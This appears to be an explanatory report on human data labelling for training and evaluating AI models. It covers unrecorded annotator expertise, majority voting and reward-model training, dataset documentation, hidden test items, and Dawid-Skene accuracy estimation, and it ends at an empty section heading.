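# Human data labelling: unknown annotator expertise, inconsistent judgements and the effects of relabelling

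## What a human label records and what it leaves out

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to data so that a computer model can learn from them or its makers can test it. Someone looks at a photograph and types "dog", or reads an email and marks it as spam. A model that processes enough of these examples adjusts its internal numbers until it gives similar answers for new photographs or emails. The person judging is an annotator, the thing they judge is an item, and their answer is a label. Most labels are just a word, a click or a number from one to five. Usually nobody records what the annotator knew, how they read the instructions or how sure they felt, so anyone who later audits or corrects the label has to work without that information.

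Two invented cases show how much a label can leave out. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that they have a cold and asks whether they can take paracetamol on top of their cold-and-flu capsules. The chatbot replies that this is a common combination and that the user should follow the dose on each packet. An annotator has to mark the response safe or unsafe. Many cold-and-flu capsules already contain paracetamol, so someone who takes the full dose of both can go over the daily limit. A pharmacist might well mark the response unsafe for that reason, even though it reads like careful advice.

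The other case is a bank's record of a 24-year-old loan applicant with a steady income. A loan officer labelled it "refuse" because the bank lent to nobody under 25 at the time. The bank has since lowered its minimum age to 21, so the label is now wrong, although the officer made no mistake. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) use a similar scenario in *FROTE*, in which a new policy lowers the age for loan approval while the training data still reflect the old policy. The obvious remedy is relabelling, which means replacing existing labels with new ones before training or testing the model again. They point out that relabelling by hand takes a lot of human effort.

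### The path of one label

Somebody first decides which items to label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Annotators wrote the messages themselves, on any text-based task they liked, and models supplied the responses. At one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so the items were mostly what those people thought of asking, and the cold-remedy question might never have come up. The bank's records are also incomplete, because a 22-year-old who knew about the age limit probably never applied, which would leave no record to relabel.

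A label's meaning depends on the guideline, the instructions that tell annotators how to label. "Unsafe" could mean that a user who follows the advice could come to harm, or that the response breaks a company rule about medical topics. A finished file containing only the word "unsafe" fits either reading. In the Anthropic project, the same click had opposite meanings in different parts of the data. Annotators working on helpfulness chose the better of two responses, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. The team otherwise largely let annotators define "helpful" and "harmful" by their own intuitions.

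Commercial guidelines can be much longer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, describes intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the buyer and data vendor agree on before work starts. Outsiders seldom see them. Expert annotators may get the least guidance. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who collect data from specialists often feel it isn't their place to prescribe which factors matter, and leave a model to infer those factors from the specialists' choices.

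Recruitment also loses information about who the annotators are and what they know. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and selected them by spot-checking their writing. They did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. That may be true of tone and clarity, but good writing is weak evidence that someone knows what is in a cold remedy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents its data collection in more detail than most. It describes 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country and were explicitly told to judge by personal opinion, not an outside standard.

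Labels tend to leave out the annotator's hesitation and reasons. The Anthropic interface let people show how strongly they preferred one response, but the team dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so training did not distinguish the remaining mild preferences from firm ones. Reasons are rarely recorded at all. If the loan officer had noted "under 25", the bank could find every such refusal when its policy changed. With only "refuse" on file, it can't tell an applicant it turned away for age from one it turned away for debt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built preference data with a mix of people and models, makes a similar complaint that chatbot data files contain both responses but don't record which difference between them drove the choice.

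When several annotators judge the same item, someone has to combine their labels into one, a step called aggregation. The usual method is majority vote. Suppose five people judge the cold-remedy response and three mark it safe. The file records "safe", as it would if all five had marked it safe, and does not show whether the two dissenters were the ones with medical training. The winning label may then become a gold label, meaning a label that others treat as correct when they check further work, however it was produced.

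This is not rare. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, was first released with only the average of five annotators' scores, and a later update added the individual scores. Only one officer looked at the loan record, so there was no disagreement to record.

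### Preference pairs and reward models

Asking an annotator whether a response is safe produces a label for one item. Chatbot developers more often show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and record which one the annotator prefers, which produces a preference pair. Lambert attributes this practice to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A preference pair records only which response the annotator preferred, and sometimes both are wrong.

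Say response A is the advice to follow each packet, and response B tells the user to check whether the capsules contain paracetamol first. To learn from thousands of such pairs, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

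The probability is calculated by subtracting B's score from A's and applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), to the gap z. The result is always between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that only the gap matters. Adding ten to every score would therefore change no prediction, and a score of 4 alone doesn't show whether a response is safe.

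Training works backwards from the recorded choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe: take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, score both responses, and compute the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. It is about 0.31 if the model gave the annotator's choice a 73% chance, and about 1.31 if the model gave it 27%. Training adjusts the scores to widen the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the strength of the adjustment is one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. A mistaken label can therefore have a large effect. If the model already favours the better response by a gap of 3, a correct label produces an adjustment with a strength of about 0.05. A mistaken label produces one of about 0.95, which is some twenty times stronger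 and in the wrong direction. Training on other, similar pairs may or may not undo this change.

The formula also shows that majority voting pushes the model towards confidence even when annotators disagree. If all five votes are entered separately, three for B and two for A, the penalty is lowest when the model gives B a 60% chance, a gap of about 0.4. If the votes are collapsed into a single "B preferred" label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would for a unanimous vote.

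The formula has no term for the person who judged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions, as independence across pairs with no annotator effects. Two others are that one number can capture a preference and that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These assumptions often fail in practice. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course built on the textbook, notes that the single score has to reflect honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

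Developers then use the score as the reward in further training. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models' probabilities matched how often annotators chose each response, and for the model trained only on helpfulness data they matched very well. This is only partly reassuring, because it means the model predicted the annotators' choices accurately even where the annotators were wrong. The same team noticed that annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

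### Where human labels stand in 2026

Models now do much of the labelling and grading that people used to do. Lambert writes that many teams new to this kind of training skip human data altogether and use feedback from a model or somebody else's reward model. A program can often check answers without human judgement in mathematics, or where a prompt demands an exact format. The balance of human and machine preferences used to train the newest models is not public.

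People still contribute, however. In the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among its training sources and also describes hiring people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users contribute too. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists thumbs and feedback buttons as one way the company collects user data.

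The high pay offered to experts suggests that their judgement is still scarce. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some of these experts never label a response directly. Contractors at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with specialists, help create the tasks and scoring rubrics for a benchmark in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking (Fortune, 2026). When answers are graded with such a rubric, one person's judgement, including any mistakes, affects every score.

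Human labels are also still the standard for judging automatic ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several ways of labelling preference pairs against a set of gold labels from people. Models working with human guidance matched the gold labels best. People working without a model's help did worse than the guided models, especially on objective questions, where a model with tools can look things up. This result favours machine labelling, but it depends on treating a set of human labels as correct.

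### Three separate unknowns

Someone who inherits a file of labels does not know how expert the annotator was, how consistent the judgements are, or how changing a label would affect the model. Answering one of these questions would not settle the other two.

Suppose the bank or the chatbot company identifies its annotators and learns that a pharmacist labelled the cold-remedy response. A second pharmacist might still disagree with the label because paracetamol packets usually warn against combining products. The first pharmacist might also label a near-identical response differently a month later, which is a failure of self-consistency. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns of lazy or heuristic assessments even among experts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency varies across domains and affects the result of aggregation, so a consistency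 figure from one subject cannot safely be applied to another.

High consistency does not prove that annotators know the subject. Five people who have never read the back of a capsule packet may all mark the response safe, and do so again next month. Loan officers who always applied the old age limit produced consistent labels, but their labels for applicants between 21 and 24 were all out of date.

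Even when annotators are known to be experts and their consistency has been measured, the effect of their mistakes on the model remains uncertain. It depends largely on whether the errors are random, falling evenly across items, or directional, leaning one way on a recognisable kind of item. Random errors can partly cancel out in training. Bai and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, when coin flips would give about 50%. Yet their largest reward model, trained on those annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only about 320 examples and the team suspected that the sample was a poor one. If annotators shared a preference for confident answers with broken links, the resulting errors would not cancel in this way, because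 they would all push the model in the same direction.

In the loan data, changing one 24-year-old's label from "refuse" to "approve" may have no effect if hundreds of similar records are still labelled "refuse". Changing all of them might work, but it might also teach the model to approve young applicants with heavy debts. We would have to retrain the model, or estimate well what retraining would do, to find out. Measuring the effect of a label also doesn't show whether the label was right. An experiment could establish that marking the cold-remedy response unsafe makes a chatbot more cautious about medicines, but the pharmacists could still disagree about whether it should be more cautious.

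Outsiders can seldom run that experiment on a commercial model. Lambert calls the link from guideline to data to behaviour an "unaudited gap". As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

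## Finding out who the annotators were and how accurate they are

An auditor who inherits a set of labels should first look for its documentation. This is quick to read and may record facts that are almost impossible to reconstruct later, such as which instructions an annotator was following. Most datasets come with only part of the information an auditor needs, and some of that may be wrong, so the auditor then has to test the annotators or estimate their accuracy from the labels.

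### What a usable record contains

Suppose the chatbot company had kept a full record of who judged the cold-remedy response. The entry might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID | A-0417, the same code in every batch | Find everything else this person labelled |
| Claimed qualification | Pharmacist | Decide which items suit this person |
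| Verified qualification | Recruiter found the name in the public register on 3 March | Tell a checked claim from an unchecked one |
| Training | Two practice rounds with feedback | Compare trained and untrained annotators |
| Guideline version | 2.3 | Find labels that follow old instructions |
| Time on item | 41 seconds | Look for labels that someone gave without reading |
| Pay | $45 an hour | See whether annotators had a reason to rush |
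| AI tools | None | Look for labels that may be a chatbot's opinion |
| Employer and batch | Subcontractor B, batch 2 | Trace a problem to one supplier or week |

The ID is a code because a name would identify the annotator. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) warn in *CrowdWorkSheets* that publishing personal details with a dataset can make annotators identifiable even without names. The company could keep the full entry private and publish totals, such as the number of pharmacists. Internally, each annotator's code has to stay the same across batches so that the company can find all of that person's labels if it learns they were careless or unqualified.

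In the loan example, a guideline version on each record would have shown the bank which refusals came before the new age limit. The date of each label matters even when the rules stay the same, because annotators are often unsure early in a project and their first labels may not match their later ones (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*). Buyers of preference data allow for this and expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

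### What dataset makers publish

Published datasets rarely come with anything close to this much information about their annotators. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined papers on training models to classify tweets, 74 of which used newly collected human labels. About 24% of these 74 papers did not identify the annotators even in general terms, and 85% gave no details of any training the annotators received. Eleven of the teams had hired annotators through crowdwork platforms, and none reported what they paid.

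Research on tweets might have been unusually casual, so a follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), covered medicine, the physical sciences and the social sciences. In a random sample of 200 papers, 45 had new human labels. Of these, 42% did not state who the annotators were, 69% did not mention pay and 84% did not mention training. The two studies' samples are too small to compare fields, but reporting was poor in both.

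*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the latest count and a much larger one, covering 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details from each paper. To check it, the team labelled 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements through discussion. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. Individual entries may well be wrong, but the broad pattern is probably sound. The table gives the share of tasks for which papers reported each detail.

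| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 87% | 92% |
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 20% | 40% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 37% | 63% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18% | 32% |

Most of these figures rose. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that prompts authors to report such details, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it had a substantial immediate effect. Reporting was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. They also found that papers report less when people are grading a model's output than when people are building a dataset, even though a paper's main claim often rests on those grades.

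The same count lists annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but about 40% of all tasks are included only because they seemed to need no special knowledge. Papers stated a level of expertise for about 47% of tasks. Both this count and the study of tweet papers rely on the papers' own descriptions of expertise. In the tweet study, the "experts / professionals" category included students whom one paper described as knowledgeable about emojis.

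Some teams train their annotators well and never mention it, so a missing detail doesn't prove that the work was careless. An auditor can write to the team and ask. It is harder to find out whether annotators used AI tools, because none of the 26 categories in the 2026 count covers it.

### What templates and laws ask for

Researchers have proposed standard forms for recording information about annotators. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) is a general questionnaire for anyone releasing data. It covers who took part in collecting the data, whether they were students, contractors or online recruits, and how much they earned.

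Díaz and colleagues wrote a more detailed set of questions specifically for labelling. Developers give the exact instructions, their assumptions about annotators, any summary statistics on annotators' backgrounds, the platform and the pay. They also explain how individual answers became final labels, and whether a change in some condition or definition, such as a bank's minimum age, could make the dataset less useful.

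A developer could answer every question in *CrowdWorkSheets* and still leave gaps in the record above. None of the questions covers how anyone checked a claimed qualification or whether annotators used AI. A completed form also describes the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't link each label to the person who gave it.

The law requires less. The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer of a loan model must manage its data properly, including annotation and labelling, and describe its labelling procedures in the technical documentation where relevant. Regulators can demand that documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document where their data came from and how they curated it, and publish a summary of their training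 content. Neither duty requires them to record who the annotators were.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe the types of labels. A description such as "safety ratings of chatbot responses" seems to be enough. The developer does not have to say whether the ratings came from pharmacists, students or another chatbot.

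### How the record can be wrong

A complete record can still be misleading, since much of it consists of what annotators and suppliers chose to report. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how AI companies spread the work over many contractors. One annotator in Colombia, Oskarina Fuentes, works for five platforms at once. If a developer buys labels from several of those platforms, one person could appear in the combined file as several annotators, and their repeated judgements would look like independent agreement.

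The buyer may know little about what happens further down the supply chain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts specified until customers threatened legal or financial action. Some vendors also listed companies they had never worked for as customers. A buyer therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's statement that "all annotators are qualified" without seeing how the vendor checked.

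Expert labelling pays much more than ordinary labelling, which gives people a reason to overstate what they know. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, has a subsidiary that offers $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology. Another of its subsidiaries pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours, according to Dawn, although Scale AI told AFP that its rates match or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. A check at sign-up would catch some false claims, but the person who passed it might later lend or sell the account, and someone else could then work under the verified qualification. Repeating the identity check at unannounced times would make this harder.

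Qualified people can also be given work they aren't prepared for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% reported regularly receiving tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report also describes complaints about unclear evaluation metrics. AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, so it has a stake in the findings, and 160 people may not represent the whole workforce. But if the answers are roughly typical, a short time on an item may reflect a deadline more than laziness.

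Unclear standards can change what a label means. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of annotators on crowdwork platforms said their work had been rejected or gone unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. They also describe annotators who guess what the client wants when an item is ambiguous. An annotator who thinks the cold-remedy advice is risky might mark it safe because the client seems to like helpful chatbots. Someone reading the file could not tell that the label was a guess about what the client wanted.

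AI tools make it still harder to know whose judgement a label records. Often the client supplies a tool in which a model proposes a label and the annotator accepts or changes it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that annotators in this arrangement are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Annotators can also paste items into a chatbot on their own initiative. An older defence against careless work was to ask for a short explanation with each answer, even if nobody would read it, on the theory that people who had to explain themselves would take more care. This probably works less well now that a chatbot can write the explanation too.

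The client can easily log annotators' use of the tools it provides. Private use of a chatbot is much harder to detect, and annotators have an obvious reason to lie when asked about it if the rules forbid it. The client can still test the quality of their labels.

### Hidden test items

Projects usually test annotators' accuracy by mixing items with known answers into the ordinary work, without telling annotators which ones they are. Experts normally label these items beforehand. If annotators get too many wrong, the project manager can retrain them, send their work back or stop giving them work. Some projects give a similar qualification test before the work begins. Among the dataset papers with human labels that Klie and colleagues studied, 9% reported using hidden test items and 18% reported using a qualification test.

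Many tests are too short to be of much use. Suppose an annotator gets 16 out of 20 right. The score is 80%, but a person who would get 70% right in the long run can have a lucky day, and one who would get 90% can have an unlucky one. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run accuracies that fit the score reasonably well. One standard way to calculate it, the Wilson interval, uses the score s, the number of items n and z = 1.96:

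centre = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 out of 20, the centre is about 0.75 and the half-width about 0.17, so the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. That range includes annotators who are only slightly better than a coin flip as well as annotators most projects would be very glad to have.

A hiring test can admit more weak annotators than good ones if many more weak ones apply. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, an annotator with a true accuracy of 90% passes about 96% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 70% passes about 24% of the time. If 100 people with 90% accuracy and 1,000 with 70% accuracy apply, about 96 good annotators and 238 mediocre ones pass, so most of those who pass are people the test was supposed to keep out. Retakes make this worse, because someone with 70% accuracy who can open new accounts and try three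 times has about a 56% chance of passing at least once.

Longer tests measure accuracy more precisely but cost more. A score of 160 out of 200 gives an interval of about 74% to 85%. Few annotators would want to answer 200 test questions before starting a job, but a manager can hide the questions among the ordinary items. If one item in 20 is a hidden test, an annotator will have answered 200 of them after 4,000 items. The tweet study by Geiger and colleagues also mentions a method that gives more known items to annotators who get them wrong, so the manager collects the most evidence about the annotators whose accuracy is most in doubt.

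An annotator can get a high overall score without recognising any unsafe responses. Suppose 17 of the 20 test items are safe responses and three are unsafe. An annotator who marks everything safe without reading gets 17 right, one more than our annotator with 16. The manager should score safe and unsafe items separately and include far more than three unsafe ones, so that the score on them is meaningful.

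The answer key may be wrong as well. Klie and colleagues collected estimates of error rates in widely used datasets, including about 6% for the test portion of one and about 24% for another. If 6% of the answers in a two-label test are wrong, an annotator who makes no mistakes will score about 94% on average, while one who makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key can score 100%.

Some items may have no single right answer to put in the key. Díaz and colleagues imagine researchers who want tweets rated for toxicity. The researchers agree among themselves that certain tweets are unambiguously toxic, and they reject any annotator who doesn't mark them as toxic. This test selects people who share the researchers' view. That may be what the researchers want, but they should record it as a choice of viewpoint, not as a measure of accuracy.

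### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Often there are no gold labels, or too few to test everyone. If several annotators have labelled the same items, how often they agree still gives some evidence of their accuracy. An annotator who keeps disagreeing with colleagues who mostly agree with each other is probably making more mistakes than they are. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a method that estimates the true labels and the annotators' accuracy together.

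The problem looks circular. Anyone who knew the true labels could easily work out how accurate each annotator was. Equally, anyone who knew how accurate each annotator was could work out the most likely true labels by giving more weight to the better ones. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess at the labels and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each item a starting probability for each possible label, based on the votes. If three people marked the cold-remedy response safe and two marked it unsafe, it starts as 60% safe and 40% unsafe.
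2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct and calculate each annotator's record. For each true label, this is how often the annotator chooses each possible answer. An annotator who marked the cold-remedy response safe gets 0.6 of a correct answer on a safe item and 0.4 of a wrong answer on an unsafe one. Also calculate how common each label is overall.
3. Treat the annotators' records as if they were correct and recalculate the probabilities for each item. The probability that an item is unsafe is proportional to the overall share of unsafe items, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would have given the answer they gave if the item were unsafe. Do the same for safe, then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
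4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The table of an annotator's habits in step 2 is called a confusion matrix. It separates kinds of mistakes that a single accuracy figure would combine. One annotator might miss half of the unsafe responses but never flag a safe one, while another might flag everything that mentions a drug. After a few rounds, the method gives a lot of weight to an "unsafe" label from the first annotator and very little to one from the second.

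To illustrate step 3, suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, whichever label is true, and safe and unsafe responses are equally common. Ana marks a response unsafe, and Ben and Cal mark it safe. If the response is unsafe, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. So the probability that it is safe is 0.056 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 51%. A majority vote would also give the label "safe", but it wouldn't show that the evidence is almost evenly balanced. If Cal were right only 65% of the time, Ana's vote would outweigh the other two.

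With the original accuracies, a majority vote among the three is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for Ana alone. Paying Ben and Cal barely improved the labels, but it did make it possible to estimate Ana's accuracy.

The estimate is easiest to follow when there are two labels and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Say two annotators have accuracies p and q and make their mistakes independently, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

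A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If an annotator is right with probability p, then 2p − 1 measures how far they are above guessing. It is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Two annotators give only one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for both, but three annotators form three pairs and so give three equations with three unknowns.

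Suppose we have no gold labels and know only that Ana and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ana and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two results that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This is the square of 2p − 1, where p is Ana's accuracy, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Ben, an accuracy of 0.8. Dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.4 for Cal, an accuracy of 0.7.

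However, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce exactly the same rates of agreement, because people who are usually wrong also tend to agree with each other. The calculation can't rule out this second solution, so we have to assume that the annotators do better than guessing. That is usually reasonable, but it could fail if, for example, everyone misread the guideline and swapped the two labels.

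Chance can also distort the result when annotators share few items. With 100 items in common, Ben and Cal could easily agree on 57 of them instead of 62. Ana's squared figure would then be 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.14, or about 1.1, which implies an accuracy of 102%. The auditor can tell that this estimate is wrong because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but other chance results could be just as wrong and still look plausible.

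Few dataset makers use probabilistic methods such as Dawid and Skene's. Klie and colleagues found them in about 1% of the papers where aggregation was relevant, and majority voting in 34%. They note that majority voting is often hard to beat, as with Ana, Ben and Cal. Probabilistic methods should help most when annotators differ widely in skill or lean towards one label.

### When annotators share a misconception

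All of these calculations assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. If they do, a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single annotator. For example, if three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With enough annotators of this kind, the majority would be right almost every time.

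Now suppose one item in ten is a medicine question like the cold-remedy one, where the danger is an ingredient that two products share. None of the annotators knows to look for this, so they all wrongly mark these responses safe. To keep the comparison fair, each annotator is still right on 80% of items overall, and so is right on about 89% of the other items.

| Number of annotators | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared misconception on 10% of items |
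|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | just under 90% |

Adding more similar annotators cannot raise the accuracy of the majority vote above 90%. A company that went from five annotators to eleven would pay more than twice as much for an improvement of about one percentage point. Nearly all the remaining errors would be dangerous medicine advice labelled "safe".

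Estimating accuracy from agreement makes the annotators look better than they are. They agree on every medicine question and on about 80% of the other items, or 82.2% overall. The formula then gives 2 × 0.822 − 1 = 0.644. The square root is 0.803, so the estimated accuracy is 90%, while the true figure is 80%. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes the annotators make errors independently, and so counts their shared errors as evidence of skill.

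The estimates become more misleading if a pharmacist who never makes a mistake joins the group. The pharmacist agrees with each of the other three on 80% of items, and 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.803 gives 0.747, so the pharmacist's estimated accuracy is 87%. The only person who is always right now has the lowest rating, so a weighted vote would give the pharmacist the least weight, and a manager who used the ratings to decide whom to drop would start with the pharmacist. All six pairs of annotators fit the formula perfectly, so nobody could detect the problem from the agreement rates alone.

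This case is invented but plausible. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if the instructions are vague and everyone misunderstands them in the same way, measures of agreement won't detect the problem. Munir and colleagues raise a related objection, that statistical models can treat a genuine difference of opinion as an error. Chatbots are another source of shared mistakes. If four annotators paste the same question into the same chatbot, they will probably get similar answers, and the formula will give all four high scores.

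If records show that annotators had the same trainer, worked for the same subcontractor or saw the same AI suggestions, they may make the same mistakes and shouldn't count as fully independent. An auditor could compare their labels with those of people outside the group, topic by topic. A difference confined to medicine questions would be worth investigating even if overall agreement looked excellent.

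Hidden test items could show whether annotators hold the misconception, as long as the person who writes the answers doesn't share it. A pharmacist would have to write the medicine questions, and the test would need enough of them. If questions about shared ingredients make up 10% of the items, a random test of 20 has about a 12% chance of containing none.

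## Checking how much expertise and familiarity change the labels

Even if the chatbot company confirms that a pharmacist marked the cold-remedy response unsafe, it won't know whether that label is better than one from somebody else, or whether pharmacists are worth their higher pay on the rest of the project. The company could find out with a fairly small experiment, as long as it is clear about what it means by an expert.

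### What "expert" can mean

"Expertise" can refer to three advantages that annotators don't always have together. Subject knowledge includes knowing, for example, that many cold-and-flu capsules contain paracetamol. Familiarity with the data comes from reading enough chatbot responses to know how they tend to go wrong, such as by sounding careful while leaving something out. Practice with the guideline means having applied this project's definition of "unsafe" often enough to know how it treats borderline cases. A pharmacist may start labelling with no experience of chatbots, and someone who has labelled chatbot responses for two years may not know what the capsules contain.

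To measure one advantage, the company has to compare people who differ in that respect and are otherwise as similar as possible.

| Advantage | Who to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Pharmacists and people with no medical training | Experience with chatbots, guideline, amount of practice |
| Familiarity with the data | Frequent and rare chatbot users | Medical knowledge, guideline, amount of practice |
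| Practice with the guideline | One group split at random, so that half get practice rounds with feedback | Profession, experience with chatbots |

Every group should label the same items, and someone outside the groups has to supply the correct answers. Practice is the easiest advantage to test because the company can choose at random who gets it. It can't randomly assign pharmacy training, so a gap between pharmacists and others might partly reflect their general education or how carefully they work.

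Say the company includes 100 unsafe medicine responses and counts how many each group recognises. In this invented example, people without medical training recognise 30% before practice and 40% after it, while pharmacists recognise 70% before and 90% after. If the company compared only practised pharmacists with unpractised laypeople, it would find a gap of 60 points and might attribute all of it to pharmacy expertise. The gap is only 40 points when neither group has practised. The company also needs enough people in each group. If only two pharmacists took part and labelled 1,000 items each, it could measure those two precisely but would still learn little about pharmacists in general.

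Few published studies separate the three advantages this cleanly. For familiarity, the closest is probably *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which asked nine people to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 60 non-fiction articles. The articles needed no special knowledge, and nobody received training or feedback. The four people who didn't use chatbots for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. The five who often used chatbots for writing recognised 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The non-users were nearly as confident as the frequent users, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39. The non-users treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words models overuse.

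The team noticed that one frequent user did almost perfectly and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, so the comparison wasn't random. All four still did well on the same articles. Familiarity with one model didn't always carry over to another. One frequent user who had never used Claude wrongly flagged 30% of human articles in the Claude round, after flagging none in the first round. Another recognised 86.7% of articles from GPT-4o but only 16.7% from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. A company that relies on familiar annotators should therefore test them again when the model changes.

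Practice doesn't necessarily make up for missing subject knowledge, even in someone with a related qualification. For *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020) spent six months training a hospital doctor with ten years' experience in neurology and stroke medicine to label written reports of brain scans as normal or abnormal. The neurologist's labels matched those of neuroradiologists, the specialists who write such reports, 92.7% of the time, but the neurologist missed almost 23% of the abnormal reports. Neurologists often read these reports at work, so the doctor wasn't new to them. This was only one doctor, and another might have done better, but a recruiter who checked only for a medical degree would not have distinguished a neurologist from a neuroradiologist.

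### Comparing experts with crowds and language models

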